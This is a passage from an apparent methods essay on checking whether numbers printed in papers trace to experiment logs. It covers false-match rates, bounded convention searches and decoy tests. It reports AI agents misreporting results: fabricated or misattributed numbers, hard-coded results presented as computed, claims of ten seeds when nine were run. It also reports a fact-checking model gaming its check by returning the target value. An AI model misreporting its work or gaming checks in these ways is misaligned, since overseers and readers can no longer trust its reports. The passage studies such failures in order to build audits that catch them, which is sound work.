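About 30% of the claims did not state the function, much as machine-learning papers often omit whether a score is a mean or a maximum. Jo and colleagues chose the 0.999 because it worked well on their test articles, so AggChecker may do worse on new ones. AggChecker also applies only one function per query. The 73.3 in the invented log requires two, a maximum within each run and then a mean over runs, so AggChecker could find it only if the database already listed each run's best score.

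One of the false claims was the football article's count of three bans for repeated substance abuse, where the database gave four. The author explained that the data had been updated after publication. Experiment logs can also change if researchers add runs to a project after submitting the paper, so the auditor should compare the dates of the runs with the submission date.

### Language models that write the queries

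*CEDAR* (Jayasekara and Trummer, 2025) replaced the keyword matching with language models, which can write more complex queries. Jayasekara and Trummer report significantly higher accuracy than earlier methods on newspaper and Wikipedia articles. The program tries cheap methods first and, only if those fail, uses an agent that can explore the database over several steps.

The CEDAR paper found that the model could cheat if it saw the number it was supposed to check. Given a sentence about two fatal accidents involving Malaysia Airlines, the model wrote a query that just returned 2. CEDAR therefore replaces the number with "x" and tells the agent only whether its result is close, too high or too low. These hints weaken the protection, since an agent can keep trying queries until one comes close. Hiding the number would also be sensible in an audit of experiment logs, because the auditor or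 the model would have to choose a calculation from the description in the paper being audited.

Two of CEDAR's rules would need changing for such an audit. CEDAR treats a query as plausible if its result has the same order of magnitude as the printed number. On the invented log, this rule would accept every accuracy, including the baseline's. CEDAR also marks a claim as correct if no method produces a working query, when "undecided" would be more accurate.

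Other recent systems give more detail about how they reach a verdict. *Thucy* (Theologitis and Suciu, 2025) searches several databases and prints the exact queries behind each verdict. It was right on 94.3% of claims in TabFact, a standard test, 5.6 points better than the previous best. *Evergreen* (2026) checks summaries that language models write about large tables by turning each claim into a query and recording which data support the verdict. With a strong model, it reached an F1 score of 0.94 (F1 combines precision and recall, and 1 is perfect).

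Models do worse on harder material. *ClaimDB* (2026) tests whether they can tell if the data in a large database support a claim, contradict it or don't settle it. More than half of the 30 models scored below 55%. Newer models would probably do better, but none of these benchmarks uses experiment logs, in which dozens of nearly equal accuracies may differ only in their seed and step number.

### Calculations that print the same value

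If all folds have the same size, the average of the fold accuracies always equals the accuracy from pooled counts, so no test can show which one the authors used, and it makes no difference to the reader. With nearly equal folds, the two are usually too close to distinguish. In a five-fold example from Fazekas and Kovács, both accuracies are 0.8290, but precision, the share of positive predictions that are correct, is 0.7606 when averaged over folds and 0.7465 from pooled counts. An auditor can therefore tell which calculation the authors used if the paper also reports precision.

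Other calculations agree only by chance. In the invented log, the mean and the median at the best test checkpoints are both exactly 0.733, so more decimals wouldn't help. The assumed priors made the mean five times as likely as the median, and Bayes' rule leaves that ratio unchanged because both were certain to give 73.3. Results on a second dataset would probably distinguish the two.

Two checkpoint rules can also lead to the same score. For one model in FREA, the reported and final checkpoints both score 52.0 on one measure and 58.1 on another. Their averages over four measures differ (54.6 and 54.2), so an auditor could still tell the checkpoints apart. But if the last checkpoint of every run also has the best validation score, the two rules choose the same models, so all their means, spreads and improvements are identical.

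Knowing which calculation the authors used matters more when the possible calculations support different conclusions, as when 72.0 is both the five-seed mean and seed 5's score. If the paper gives neither a spread nor the number of seeds, readers can find out which one the authors reported only by asking them or finding a saved record of the calculation.

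## How often a wrong number finds a match

The nine calculations on the invented log give seven different accuracies for the method, from 72.0 to 74.8. That range contains 29 numbers at one decimal place. A made-up number picked uniformly at random from those 29 would match one of the seven accuracies 24% of the time (7/29). An auditor who knew only that the number matched couldn't tell whether it was made up or was an honest result with an unclear reporting convention.

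Accepting more sources raises the rate of false matches. An auditor who also accepts the score of any single run adds 72.4, 72.8 and 73.5, which brings the total to ten values and the rate to 34%.

### Range, decimals and tolerance

If someone made up a result, the chance of a false match is the share of the numbers they might have printed that agree with at least one candidate value. The table shows how this chance changes for the method's accuracy.

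| Numbers the inventor might print | How many | How many match | False-match rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 72.0 to 74.8 | 29 | 7 | 24% |
| 70.0 to 76.0 | 61 | 7 | 11% |
| 60.0 to 80.0 | 201 | 7 | 3.5% |
| 72.00 to 74.80 (two decimals) | 281 | 7 | 2.5% |
| 72 to 75 (whole numbers) | 4 | 4 | 100% |
| 72.0 to 74.8, accepting a gap of 0.1 | 29 | 17 | 59% |
| 72.0 to 74.8, accepting a gap of 0.2 | 29 | 25 | 86% |

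The choice of range is a matter of judgement, but the narrow one seems closer to the truth. Someone who invents a result usually wants it to beat a known rival without looking suspicious, so the number will probably fall near the real ones. A second decimal cuts the rate of false matches about tenfold if the log is precise enough to use it, but the check is useless here if results are reported as whole numbers.

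Some real checkers use a much looser tolerance than any in the table. *ScientistOne* (2026) describes a system that runs experiments and writes papers about them. It tags each sentence that contains a number with the log line the number came from, and a program accepts the number if it is within 5% of the logged value. Of 639 numbers in 15 papers, 627 passed. The tag is a safeguard because it limits the program to one comparison per number. But if the logged value were 72.0, any claim from 68.4 to 75.6 would still pass. If the program searched all seven candidates with the same tolerance, it would accept about half of the numbers from 60.0 to 80.0.

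The more wrong numbers a paper contains, the less likely they are to all look possible. Brown and Heathers (2016), in *The GRIM test*, calculated this for psychology papers, where people often answer in whole numbers. Twenty-eight such answers can't average 5.19, because a total of 145 gives 5.18 and a total of 146 gives 5.21. With 75 people, only 75 of the 100 two-decimal endings can occur, so a mistyped mean still looks possible 75% of the time. The chance that six such means all look possible is 0.75⁶, or 17.8%.

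By the same arithmetic, three made-up accuracies from three experiments like the invented one would all match only 1.4% of the time. If a paper had ten made-up accuracies, at least one would match 94% of the time. A single match in a paper with many numbers is therefore very weak evidence.

### Why improvements match so easily

A claimed improvement depends on two scores and a formula. With nine conventions for the method's score, nine for the baseline's and four formulas, there are 9 × 9 × 4 = 324 possible calculations. If both scores must follow the same convention, there are 9 × 4 = 36.

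The invented log has only final checkpoints for the baseline, with a mean of 64.0, a median of 63.6 and a best seed of 65.2, so an auditor can do 9 × 3 × 4 = 108 of the 324 calculations. Suppose a paper prints a made-up gain between 10.0% and 15.0%, and the auditor allows for the possibility that "%" means percentage points. Of the 51 possible numbers, 31 (61%) match at least one calculation. For example, 14.3% matches because the method's median at the checkpoints chosen on validation data (72.7) is 14.3% above the baseline's median at the final checkpoint. If both scores must follow the same convention, 12 calculations remain and only 6 of the 51 numbers (12%) match.

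When an auditor can't list every candidate value, a formula gives a rough estimate. If n candidates fall independently and evenly over M printable numbers, the chance that a made-up number matches at least one is

1 − (1 − 1/M)ⁿ

For improvements from 0.1 to 30.0 in steps of 0.1, M is 300. The formula then gives a 66% chance that a wrong number matches at least one of 324 calculations, and an 11% chance for 36 calculations. Real candidates aren't independent, since many share a score, and their values tend to cluster.

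An auditor who tries 324 calculations and reports the one that fits has the same problem as a researcher who is free to analyse one dataset in many ways. *Addressing researcher degrees of freedom through minP adjustment* treats that freedom as a multiple-testing problem, in which each extra test is another chance of a false positive.

Some searching is still necessary because honest authors sometimes describe their calculations wrongly. *The reproducibility of statistical results in psychological research* reports an attempt to reproduce 232 key claims from the raw data behind 46 articles. The attempt succeeded for 163 claims, but 18 of these required a different analysis from the one the article described. Each claim had a test statistic, its degrees of freedom and a p value to reproduce, so those 18 matches are less likely to be due to chance than 18 matches to isolated percentages would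 be.

### Inventors who don't pick at random

The rates above assume that the inventor picks every number in the range equally often, but people and language models favor some numbers over others. Ansari (2026), in *3, 7, 14, 17, 42*, calculated the probability that language models assign to each possible answer when a user asks for a random whole number. Models trained to follow instructions almost completely avoided multiples of ten. When the range was 1 to 10, their most likely answer was 7 in 28 of 33 test conditions. In the surveys that Ansari cites, 28% of people chose 7 from the digits 0 to 9.

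Inventing an accuracy is a different task, so these habits may not apply. If they do, they could raise or lower the false-match rate. Between 72.0 and 74.8, someone who avoided a final 0 would match on 6 of 26 possible values (23%), and someone who used only a final 3 or 7 would match on 2 of 6 (33%).

A larger problem is that the inventor may have seen the log. They can then report the highest candidate, 74.8, as a mean over five seeds, which will always match. They can also look for a calculation that gives the number they want. An AI agent that writes a paper about its own experiments normally has access to all the files from them, so the 24% isn't an upper limit on how often its false numbers would match.

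### Papers and files from nine AI agents

A recent benchmark makes it possible to measure false matches on real files. *Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) collects 15 open research problems from ten scientists, nearly all with ties to US national laboratories, in fields such as quantum computing, plasma physics and materials science. Each of nine AI agents received a published paper with its code and data and had to write a follow-up paper in a direction one of the scientists had proposed. The agents also submitted their code and logs, and their instructions required every number in the paper to trace to a log entry.

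A language model, GPT-6-Astra, graded the 135 submissions four times each. None met all the scientists' conditions, and 114 failed the integrity check, which a paper fails if it breaks any of several rules. In 85 submissions, reported numbers contradicted the recorded evidence. The model flagged only two for presenting hard-coded results as computed ones, and 128 for lacking required files or records. The missing material could include per-seed training logs, which an auditor needs to recalculate a mean.

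The figure of 114 depends on the judge. When Alfaqeeh and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 regrade 30 of the submissions, it passed 12 on integrity, while the official judge had passed 6. Many of the recorded failures were small mismatches between what the paper reported and what the agent did, such as a claim of ten seeds when the agent had run nine.

Alfaqeeh and colleagues then looked at individual numbers. Of the 256 that they labelled by hand, 45 turned out to be settings or extraction errors. That left 211 reported results:

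| Label | Meaning | Claims |
|---|---|---|
| Traceable | A file gives this value for the quantity described | 158 |
| Wrong source | The value occurs only for something else | 47 |
| Not found | No available file supports the value | 6 |

The agents' files contained 47 of the 53 unsupported numbers (89%) under another source. The share is 81% after correcting for how the sample was drawn.

### The context score and the decoy test

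To trace numbers automatically, Alfaqeeh and colleagues wrote a program that first finds the entries that match a claim at its printed precision. It then compares the words around the claim with the words that label each matching entry. For a number in running text, it uses the surrounding 160 characters, and for a table cell it uses the row label, column header and caption. An entry's words come from its name in the file and the file's path. If C is the set of words around the claim and E the set for the entry, the context score is

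s = |C ∩ E| / (√|C ∪ E| × √|C|)

The numerator counts the words the two sets share, and |C ∪ E| counts the distinct words in the two combined. The score is 1 if the sets are identical and 0 if they have no word in common. The program requires a score of at least 0.12.

A claim can get a high score by luck when a file contains many similar numbers, so the program also tests ten deliberately false values, called decoys. They lie 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 units of the last printed decimal place above and below the claim. The program certifies the claim only if it scores higher than all ten decoys. *A cross-validation scheme for machine learning algorithms in shotgun proteomics* describes a similar method for identifying proteins. Researchers also match their measurements against shuffled or reversed protein sequences that don't occur in nature, and use the number of those matches to estimate how many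 of the matches to real sequences are wrong.

For example, two entries matched the entropy of 0.8749 bits mentioned earlier, and the better one had a context score of 0.38. The program certified the claim because none of the decoys, which ranged from 0.8739 to 0.8759, scored as high. For the encoder result of 0.1000, the best of the 24 matching entries scored 0.11, just below the threshold.

On the invented log, the same test would treat a single score and a mean differently. Suppose a paper reports 72.0, surrounded by the words "method", "final", "test", "accuracy" and "mean". The only matching entry is seed 5's, with the words "method", "final", "test", "accuracy", "seed" and "5". The two sets share four of seven distinct words, so the score is 4 / (√7 × √5), or 0.68. But two of the decoys, 71.2 and 72.8, are the final scores of seeds 1 and 2, and their labels fit equally well, so the program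 wouldn't certify the claim. If the words included "seed 5" instead of "mean", the correct entry would score 1.00 and the decoys 0.77, and the claim would pass.

### How many false numbers passed

The table shows what each part of the test adds. The first two columns of figures cover the 211 labelled results. For the last column, Alfaqeeh and colleagues shifted each of 1,351 claims by seven units in the last decimal place, an offset the program doesn't use for its own decoys.

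| Test | Claims accepted | Of those, traceable | Shifted values accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value appears anywhere | 208 | 158 | 87.4% |
| Ignore bulk data, such as long arrays | 206 | 158 | 71.7% |
| Add the context score | 103 | 95 | 18.9% |
| Add the decoy test | 85 | 78 | 1.3% |

In the study, a plain search accepted 50 of the 53 unsupported numbers and about 88% of the shifted values. These rates are much higher than the 24% calculated above for the invented log because that log holds 20 scores, while an agent's working directory can hold thousands of numbers.

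The decoy test cut the acceptance of values that were certainly wrong from 18.9% to 1.3% (last column). On the labelled claims, it seems to do more harm than good, because it removed one more unsupported number but also 17 traceable ones. The decoy test mainly catches coincidences, while the context score mainly catches real values attached to the wrong result, so an auditor who is worried about invented numbers needs both.

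Of the 85 claims that the full test certified, 78 were traceable (92%, with a 95% interval from 84% to 97%). The sample contained 158 traceable claims, so the test certified about half of them, but the sample deliberately included extra certified claims. After correcting for this, the test certified only about a third of traceable claims. Most of the claims it left uncertified were traceable.

Alfaqeeh and colleagues examined 37 of the misses. In six, neighbouring values matched equally well, as happens with the 72.0 in the invented log. In 13, the program found the correct entry but the context score was slightly too low, typically because the sentence reported several numbers. In the other 18, a different entry scored best.

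The language model Claude Opus 5.5 did the same task as the program, using the labelling guide, the text around each number and the three best-matching entries. It recognised 95% of the traceable claims, about twice as many as the program. But it also accepted 19 of the 53 unsupported numbers, while the program accepted 7. All 19 were real values from the wrong source.

That comparison makes the language model look less reliable than it was. On the 129 claims not used for tuning, 89% of its acceptances were correct, the same share as for the program. It accepted more false claims largely because it accepted far more claims overall. The two methods also seem to make different mistakes, since 51 of the 52 claims that both accepted were traceable.

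### Misattribution or coincidence

Some of the wrong-source numbers involve the reporting conventions discussed earlier. One paper gave 0.045 as the relative error of its new encoder, but the matching value in the files, 0.0453, was a standard deviation from a different run. In other cases, a reported three-seed mean was a single seed's value, or a reported relative error was an absolute one. The equivalents in the invented log would be reporting seed 4's final score, 73.6, as a five-seed mean, and reporting a difference of 8.0 percentage points as a relative gain of 8.0%.

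A longer list of conventions can hide such errors. An auditor who accepts "best seed" as a candidate will find that 73.6 matches and may conclude that the paper just didn't state its convention, but if the paper calls 73.6 a mean, that claim is false. Alfaqeeh and colleagues don't report how often each pattern occurred, so an auditor can't tell from their study which confusion to expect most.

They conclude that misattribution is a major failure in this benchmark and that numbers with no source are the minority. The 47 matches out of 53 are weaker evidence for this than they appear, because the label "wrong source" required only that the value occurred for something else, which can happen by coincidence. About 88% of the deliberately false values matched something in the files, so if the agents had invented all 53 numbers near real results, about 47 would have matched by chance. Leaving out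 bulk data lowers the expected number to 38.

The individual cases are better evidence. One paper reports a fidelity of 0.9992 for the new method, but the files list it as the baseline's fidelity, so it was probably misattributed. In another paper, the only match for an overhead factor of 1.57 was a line recording that one step took 1.57 seconds. The agent is unlikely to have copied the number from there, and its true origin is unknown. The study therefore shows that real results are sometimes attached to the wrong experiment, but not that such cases make up four fifths of the unsupported numbers.

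### Honest numbers that no file contains

The program converts between fractions and percentages but doesn't calculate averages, differences or ratios. On the invented log, it would compare a claimed improvement with the 20 logged scores instead of the results of 108 calculations, which removes a large source of false matches. But it would find no match for the correct mean of 72.6 or lead of 8.0 points unless a results file contained them.

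The same gap affects the human labels. If an agent correctly averaged three scores while writing and never saved the result, the average would count as "not found" under the study's definitions, or as "wrong source" if the same digits happened to occur elsewhere. Alfaqeeh and colleagues believe that some of the six numbers labelled "not found" arose this way. Some of the 47 could have too.

The program finished checking 99 submissions that contained suitable claims, with 14,577 claims in all. On average, it certified 76% of the numbers in a GPT-6-Astra paper and 63% in a GPT-5.6-Sol paper, but only 8–17% for the other seven agents. A plain search would have made all nine agents look almost equally trustworthy, because on average at least 93% of each agent's reported values occurred somewhere in its result files.

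These figures come from one benchmark with 15 problems in the computational and physical sciences. The program couldn't process many of the largest submissions, and for GPT-6-Astra it covered only four papers. The held-out test set has only 60 labelled results, from eight submissions. A member of the research team labelled every claim, and a co-author independently labelled 48 of them.

The two annotators agreed on 45 of those 48, but only after the first revised four labels that broke the written rules. When the first annotator relabelled 20 earlier claims without seeing the original answers, five labels changed, all towards "wrong source". The true number of unsupported claims may therefore be somewhat higher than 53.

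## Limiting the search so that it cannot excuse invented numbers

An auditor who keeps trying new calculations until one gives the printed number can find a match for almost any number, even an invented one. In a bounded search, the auditor decides beforehand which conventions to try, requires one of them to reproduce a whole group of numbers, and stops when the list runs out. Some honest papers will fail this test because they used a reasonable convention that wasn't on the list.

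### Flexible analysis in psychology

Psychologists have studied the same problem in authors, who may search for a publishable result. In *False-Positive Psychology*, Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2011) simulated researchers who had some freedom in how to analyse pure noise. A test at the 5% level should give a false positive 5% of the time. When the simulated researchers could choose between two correlated outcome measures or average them, the rate rose to 9.5%. When they could also add participants after seeing the first results, control for gender and drop one of three experimental conditions, it reached 60.7%.

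"False-Positive Psychology" also reports a real experiment in which students were apparently almost a year and a half younger after hearing the Beatles' "When I'm Sixty-Four" than after hearing another song (p = 0.040). The first version of the report left out a third song, several other measures and the repeated checks of the results during data collection. The result also depended on controlling for the age of each student's father, and without that control, p was 0.33.

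Two recommendations from Simmons and colleagues apply directly to audits, even though an auditor is trying to match a printed number rather than get a p value below 0.05. They want authors to decide when to stop collecting data before they start and to report that rule, and reviewers to check that authors make arbitrary choices consistently across studies. For an audit, this means listing the conventions in advance and applying one convention to a whole table.

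Steegen et al. (2016) took a different approach, which they called multiverse analysis. They list the reasonable options at each step, run every consistent combination and show all the results. They applied it to a published study of fertility and religiosity, taking many of the options from other papers by the team that ran the study. The first experiment had 180 combinations, of which they removed 60 as inconsistent. Only 7 of the remaining 120 gave a statistically significant result. The method has since spread, and *Multicurious* (Short et al., 2026) is a guide to it for researchers in several disciplines.

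A multiverse analysis tests whether a conclusion holds under different choices, while an auditor wants to identify the one choice the authors made. The auditor can still do as multiverse analysts do and take the options from the authors' earlier papers and remove combinations that nobody would use together.

Auditors can also misuse their freedom against authors. *Replicator degrees of freedom allow publication of misleading failures to replicate* (Bryan, Yeager and O'Brien, 2019) shows that researchers who repeat a study have enough flexibility to make a true finding appear to fail. An auditor could similarly make an honest paper's results appear not to match its logs by leaving its likely convention off the list. Writing the list in advance and letting others inspect it protects authors as well as readers.

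### Rules for a bounded search

In the procedure below, a block is a group of results that the authors probably calculated in the same way, usually a table or a column.

1. Cover the disputed numbers. Divide the results into blocks, using the paper's text, captions and code.
2. List the conventions to try for each block, in this order: the one the paper states, the one in the authors' code, and a few common defaults. Save a dated copy.
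3. Uncover the numbers and calculate every cell in the block under the stated convention. Count it as a match only if every cell agrees at the printed precision.
4. If the stated convention fails, try the one in the code and then each default. Allow a default to chain at most three operations: choosing checkpoints, combining seeds and comparing with a baseline.
5. Use the same convention for the method and the baseline, unless step 1 put them in separate blocks.
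6. Record every attempt, including the failures, and how many cells it matched.
7. Stop at the first convention that matches the whole block. If the list runs out, record that nothing matched.

For the invented log, the nine calculations used so far (three checkpoint rules, each with a mean, a median and a best seed) are reasonable defaults. Authors often state only part of a convention, such as "mean of five seeds", and the auditor should then start with the defaults that agree with that part.

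Each rule closes off one way of excusing an invented number, and most of them will sometimes catch an honest paper.

| Rule | What it prevents | Honest papers it may wrongly flag |
|---|---|---|
| Write the list first | Adding a convention because it gives the printed number | Papers with a sensible convention the auditor didn't think of |
| Stated convention, code, defaults, then stop | Searching until something fits | Papers with an unusual calculation that the authors didn't describe |
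| Tolerance at the printed precision | Counting near misses as matches | Papers whose authors truncated, or calculated from rounded values |
| At most three operations | Long chains that can reach almost any number | Papers whose authors dropped outlying seeds or averaged over datasets without mentioning it |
| One convention per block | A separate excuse for each cell | Papers that combine results from different scripts or dates |
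| Same convention for method and baseline | Gains that come from unequal treatment | Papers with baselines copied from earlier work |
| Record failures | Presenting a tenth attempt as the first | None directly, though a long list of failures can make an honest paper look bad |

The limit on operations matters because allowing even one more can make an invented number much more likely to match. The nine defaults match 7 of the 29 numbers from 72.0 to 74.8. If the auditor also allows any one seed to be dropped before taking the mean, the list grows by 15 calculations and matches 15 of the 29 numbers. A made-up accuracy in that range would then pass 52% of the time instead of 24%. The limit applies only to the defaults. If the paper or the code describes a longer chain, the auditor should follow it.

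If every cell must match, a single typing error fails an honest table. In a table of 20 cells, the auditor can safely allow one mismatch, because 19 matches under one convention would be very unlikely to occur by chance. In a table of four cells, however, allowing one mismatch makes a false match about a hundred times as likely.

In *Analytic reproducibility in articles receiving open data badges*, Hardwicke, Bohn and colleagues (2021) tried to reproduce 789 values from 25 psychology articles with open data, following a plan they had registered in advance. Their search stopped at the stated convention. They repeated only the analysis that each article described, even where it looked wrong. At first, 16 of the 25 articles had at least one value that was off by 10% or more.

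The team then wrote to the authors, and six of the 16 articles became fully reproducible. Most of the problems they could trace came from unclear, incomplete or incorrect descriptions, including unclear aggregation procedures. In one case, the team had overlooked a footnote. Of the 789 values, 37 (5%) still didn't reproduce, but none of the discrepancies seemed to affect an article's conclusions. A strict search can therefore flag many honest papers when authors describe their calculations badly. It also takes time, with the median article needing seven hours of work.

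The list should include conventions other than the stated one, so that such papers are not wrongly accused of inventing numbers. An auditor who tried only the described analysis would have missed 11% of the reproducible claims in *The reproducibility of statistical results in psychological research*.

Some systems that write papers automatically restrict the search. *AutoResearchClaw* (2026) describes one that stores every value from its experiments in a registry, which the writing agent can read but not change. A program compares each number in the draft only with values from the same experimental condition, so a number reported for the method can't match a baseline score by accident. If a number in the abstract, experiments or results has no match, the system rejects the whole document.

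That is stricter than searching all the files, but the registry holds means, standard deviations and single-seed scores for each condition. Unless the program also checks which of these a sentence reports, seed 4's 73.6 could still pass as a five-seed mean. The program might also reject a correctly reported lead of 8.0 points, because the difference between two conditions isn't listed under either one.

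### One convention for four cells

Suppose a paper reports accuracies from four experiments, each with a log like the invented one. For each experiment, the nine conventions give seven different values among 29 printable numbers. If someone invented all four accuracies and the auditor may choose a convention separately for each cell, the chance that all four match is

(7/29)⁴ ≈ 0.0034

or about 1 in 300. If one convention has to explain all four cells, each convention allows only one value per cell, and the chance that a given convention matches all four is 1/29⁴. With nine conventions, the chance that at least one succeeds is at most

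9/29⁴ ≈ 0.000013

or about 1 in 79,000. The true chance is slightly lower if two conventions give the same four values.

Requiring a shared convention therefore makes a false match at least 267 times less likely (7⁴/9). This ratio doesn't depend on the 29, because if the inventor might have picked from a wider range, the chance of a false match would fall by the same factor with or without the rule. The ratio does depend heavily on the number of cells. With two cells it is about 5, and with one cell the rule has no effect.

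The calculation assumes that the inventor picked each number independently, with every value in the range equally likely, and without looking at the logs. Unequal probabilities are not a serious problem. Suppose the inventor wanted impressive results and chose only from the top 14 of the 29 numbers, which include values from three conventions. Allowing a different convention for each cell would then give a false match with probability (3/14)⁴, or 0.0021. Requiring the same convention for every cell would reduce that probability to at most 3/14⁴, or 0.00008, making a false match at least 27 times less likely.

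Dependence between the cells is a more serious problem. Someone might add 1.3 points to every real final mean. In the invented log, this changes 72.0 to 73.3, which is also the mean at the best test checkpoints. If the mean at the best test checkpoints were 1.3 points above the final mean in all four experiments, the inflated numbers would all match under that one convention.

If a paper reports the best seed's result as the mean in every cell, no limit on the search will expose it, because a single convention, reporting the best seed, matches the whole table. The auditor has to notice that this convention contradicts the caption.

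### An honest table and an invented one

The next table gives candidate values for four datasets. Dataset A is the log used throughout, and B, C and D are three more invented logs. The last two columns show how many cells each convention matches in two papers.

The honest paper reports 73.3, 82.6, 66.9 and 58.9 under the caption "mean of five seeds", without mentioning that its authors used the checkpoint with the best test score. The other paper reports 74.1, 82.4, 66.2 and 60.7 as the "mean of five seeds at the final checkpoint", but its authors made these numbers up.

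| Convention | A | B | C | D | Honest paper | Invented paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean, final | 72.0 | 81.4 | 65.3 | 57.9 | 0 | 0 |
| Mean, chosen on validation data | 72.6 | 81.7 | 66.2 | 58.2 | 0 | 1 |
| Mean, best test score | 73.3 | 82.6 | 66.9 | 58.9 | 4 | 0 |
| Median, final | 72.0 | 81.7 | 65.3 | 58.2 | 0 | 0 |
| Median, chosen on validation data | 72.7 | 81.9 | 66.0 | 58.4 | 0 | 0 |
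| Median, best test score | 73.3 | 82.4 | 66.6 | 59.1 | 1 | 1 |
| Best seed, final | 73.6 | 82.9 | 67.2 | 59.8 | 0 | 0 |
| Best seed, chosen on validation data | 74.1 | 82.9 | 67.2 | 59.8 | 0 | 1 |
| Best seed, best test score | 74.8 | 84.2 | 68.1 | 60.7 | 0 | 1 |

For the honest paper, the caption specifies the mean but not the checkpoint. Suppose the authors released no script for the table. The auditor starts with the three conventions that use a mean. The final checkpoint and then the checkpoint chosen on validation data match none of the four cells, but the checkpoint with the best test score matches all four. The auditor stops there, having found the calculation and shown that the undisclosed choice of checkpoint added between 1.0 and 1.6 points to each result.

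On dataset A alone, the auditor couldn't have ruled out the median, which is also 73.3, but the median and the best test score differ on the other three datasets. If the auditor had left the best test score off the list because reporting it is bad practice, they would have found no match and flagged real numbers as unexplained. The list should therefore include common reporting practices, even bad ones.

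For the invented paper, the stated convention matches none of the four cells. Suppose the released code also averages final scores, so it gives the auditor no new convention to try. The auditor tries the other eight conventions, but none matches more than one cell, so the search ends without a match.

The same paper would pass an unrestricted search. The search would match 74.1 to the best seed at a checkpoint chosen on validation data, 82.4 to a median at the best test checkpoints, 66.2 to a mean at checkpoints chosen on validation data, and 60.7 to the best seed at its best test checkpoint. Each match is plausible alone, but it's hard to see why anyone would calculate one column in four different ways.

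The bounded search would also detect numbers invented by adding 1.3 points to each final mean. Those numbers would be 73.3, 82.7, 66.6 and 59.2. The mean at the best test checkpoints matches only the first, because on the other datasets it is 1.2, 1.6 and 1.0 points above the final mean.

### Correcting for the number of conventions

Any search with more than one convention has some chance of a false match, which the auditor can bound. If the list has n conventions, a block has k cells, and each cell could have held any of M numbers, invented numbers pass with probability at most

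n / Mᵏ

This is a Bonferroni correction, which multiplies the chance of a false match in one attempt by the number of attempts. With nine conventions and 29 possible numbers, the upper limit on the chance of a false match is 31% for one cell, 1.1% for two and 0.04% for three. The exact chance for one cell is 24% because some conventions share a value.

The value of n is the number of conventions on the list, even if the auditor finds a match early. In the honest example, the auditor tried three conventions but would have tried all nine if necessary, so the correct limit is 9/29⁴. If the auditor adds a convention after seeing the numbers, n must also include it and any others the auditor would have been willing to add, and it is usually impossible to know how many those are.

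Simmons and colleagues rejected this kind of correction for published psychology because nobody knows how many choices the researchers had. They also worried that without an explicit rule for adjusting the threshold, the correction would become another flexible choice. An auditor who keeps a dated list and a record of every attempt largely avoids these problems, at least for the auditor's own choices.

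An audit of many blocks needs a further correction, commonly Holm's method, because some blocks will match by chance. The auditor sorts the m blocks by their chance of a false match and compares the smallest chance with 5%/m, the next with 5%/(m − 1), and so on, stopping at the first that is too large. Suppose three blocks of three, two and one cells all match. Their chances of a false match are 0.04%, 1.1% and 24%, and the thresholds are 1.7%, 2.5% and 5%, so only the matches for the two larger blocks are convincing.

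*CuraEval* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used Holm's method when comparing ways of choosing training demonstrations for robots. On one task, the researchers corrected for 25 comparisons with random selection and 28 with training on all the data. After correction, three gains over random selection were still significant, but no gains over training on all the data were. They disclose that they defined these groups of comparisons after the fact. An auditor who groups conventions or blocks after the fact loses much of the correction's protection, because the results may influence the grouping.

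### Inferring on some cells and testing on the rest

A large table allows a test that doesn't depend on the length of the list of candidate conventions. The auditor chooses some cells at random, finds the convention that fits them, and uses it to predict the others.

Suppose the auditor of the honest paper starts with datasets A and B. Only the mean at the best test checkpoints gives both reported numbers, 73.3 and 82.6. That convention predicts 66.9 for C and 58.9 for D, and both match the paper. If the authors had invented the numbers for C and D, the chance of both matching would be 1/29², or 0.12%, even if the auditor had tried hundreds of conventions on A and B.

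In the invented paper, no convention fits both A and B. Using only A, the auditor would match the printed 74.1 to the best seed at the checkpoint chosen on validation data. That convention would give 82.9, 67.2 and 59.8 for the other datasets, and none of these matches the printed value.

If two conventions fit the first cells, the auditor should test both on the remaining cells and double the estimated chance of a false match. The remaining cells must also contain new information. If the auditor inferred a convention from scores of 72.0 and 64.0, a reported gain of 8.0 points doesn't test it, because the gain is just the difference between those scores.

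Alfaqeeh and colleagues evaluated their tracing program in a similar way. They fixed its main setting before anyone labelled a claim, chose two looser settings using part of the labelled data, and froze all three before drawing a new sample of submissions. In the new sample, the program certified 29 claims at the main setting, and 27 of them were traceable.

### Running the whole search on decoys

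The formulas depend on assumptions about how people invent numbers and how the candidate values are distributed. Decoys give a more direct estimate. In the protein research mentioned earlier, the false sequences go through the same search as the real ones, as *Target-Decoy Search Strategy for Mass Spectrometry-Based Proteomics* (Elias and Gygi, 2010) explains.

For an audit, a colleague could make copies of the paper with altered results, mix them with the original and give them all to the auditor without labels. The auditor then runs the complete search on each version, including reading the captions and choosing the blocks. Testing only the final matching step would leave out the auditor's judgement, which gives the search much of its flexibility.

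The share of altered tables that pass is the error rate of the search. If none of 200 pass, the true rate is probably below 1.5% (the upper end of a 95% interval is about 3/200). A person is unlikely to work through 200 tables at several hours each, so a large test is practical only if a program or a language model does most of the searching.

The colleague should shift each cell by a different random amount in some tables, to imitate someone who invents each result, and shift every cell by the same amount in others, to imitate someone who inflates real results. A common shift is more likely to pass if the differences between conventions are similar across datasets. In the honest table, no common shift produces four matches under any of the nine conventions.

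### Papers that mix conventions

The most important objection to the shared-convention rule is that honest authors mix conventions, for example by copying a baseline's score from an earlier paper. The bounded search would then find no single convention that fits the whole table, even though every number in it is genuine.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2021) examined well-known results on Atari 100k, a set of video games with a limited amount of training. Some papers reported each run's score at the end of training, while others used protocols that involve a maximum. The 2021 paper found that the choice of protocol changed scores by more than the actual difference between the methods. A method called CURL appeared to beat another called DER when the two were scored under different protocols, but under CURL's protocol, DER scored far above the results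 reported for CURL.

A reasonable compromise is to let the convention change only at a boundary that the authors documented. A citation beside a baseline's name, a footnote about a different evaluation, or a separate results file that predates the paper would count. The auditor should mark these boundaries in step 1, while the numbers are still covered, because otherwise any cell that fails to match can be treated as its own block with its own convention.

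For the four invented cells, this exception increases the number of possible combinations from 9 to 81 when a documented boundary splits the cells into two pairs, because each pair can follow any of the nine conventions. If the auditor can instead use any two conventions and assign the cells freely, there are 36 pairs of conventions and 14 ways to divide the cells between them. Adding the nine cases with a single convention gives 36 × 14 + 9 = 513 combinations.

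| What the auditor allows | Combinations | Chance that four invented numbers pass |
|---|---|---|
| One convention for all four cells | 9 | at most 0.000013 |
| A change at one documented boundary | 81 | at most 0.00011 |
| Any two conventions, assigned freely | 513 | at most 0.00073 |
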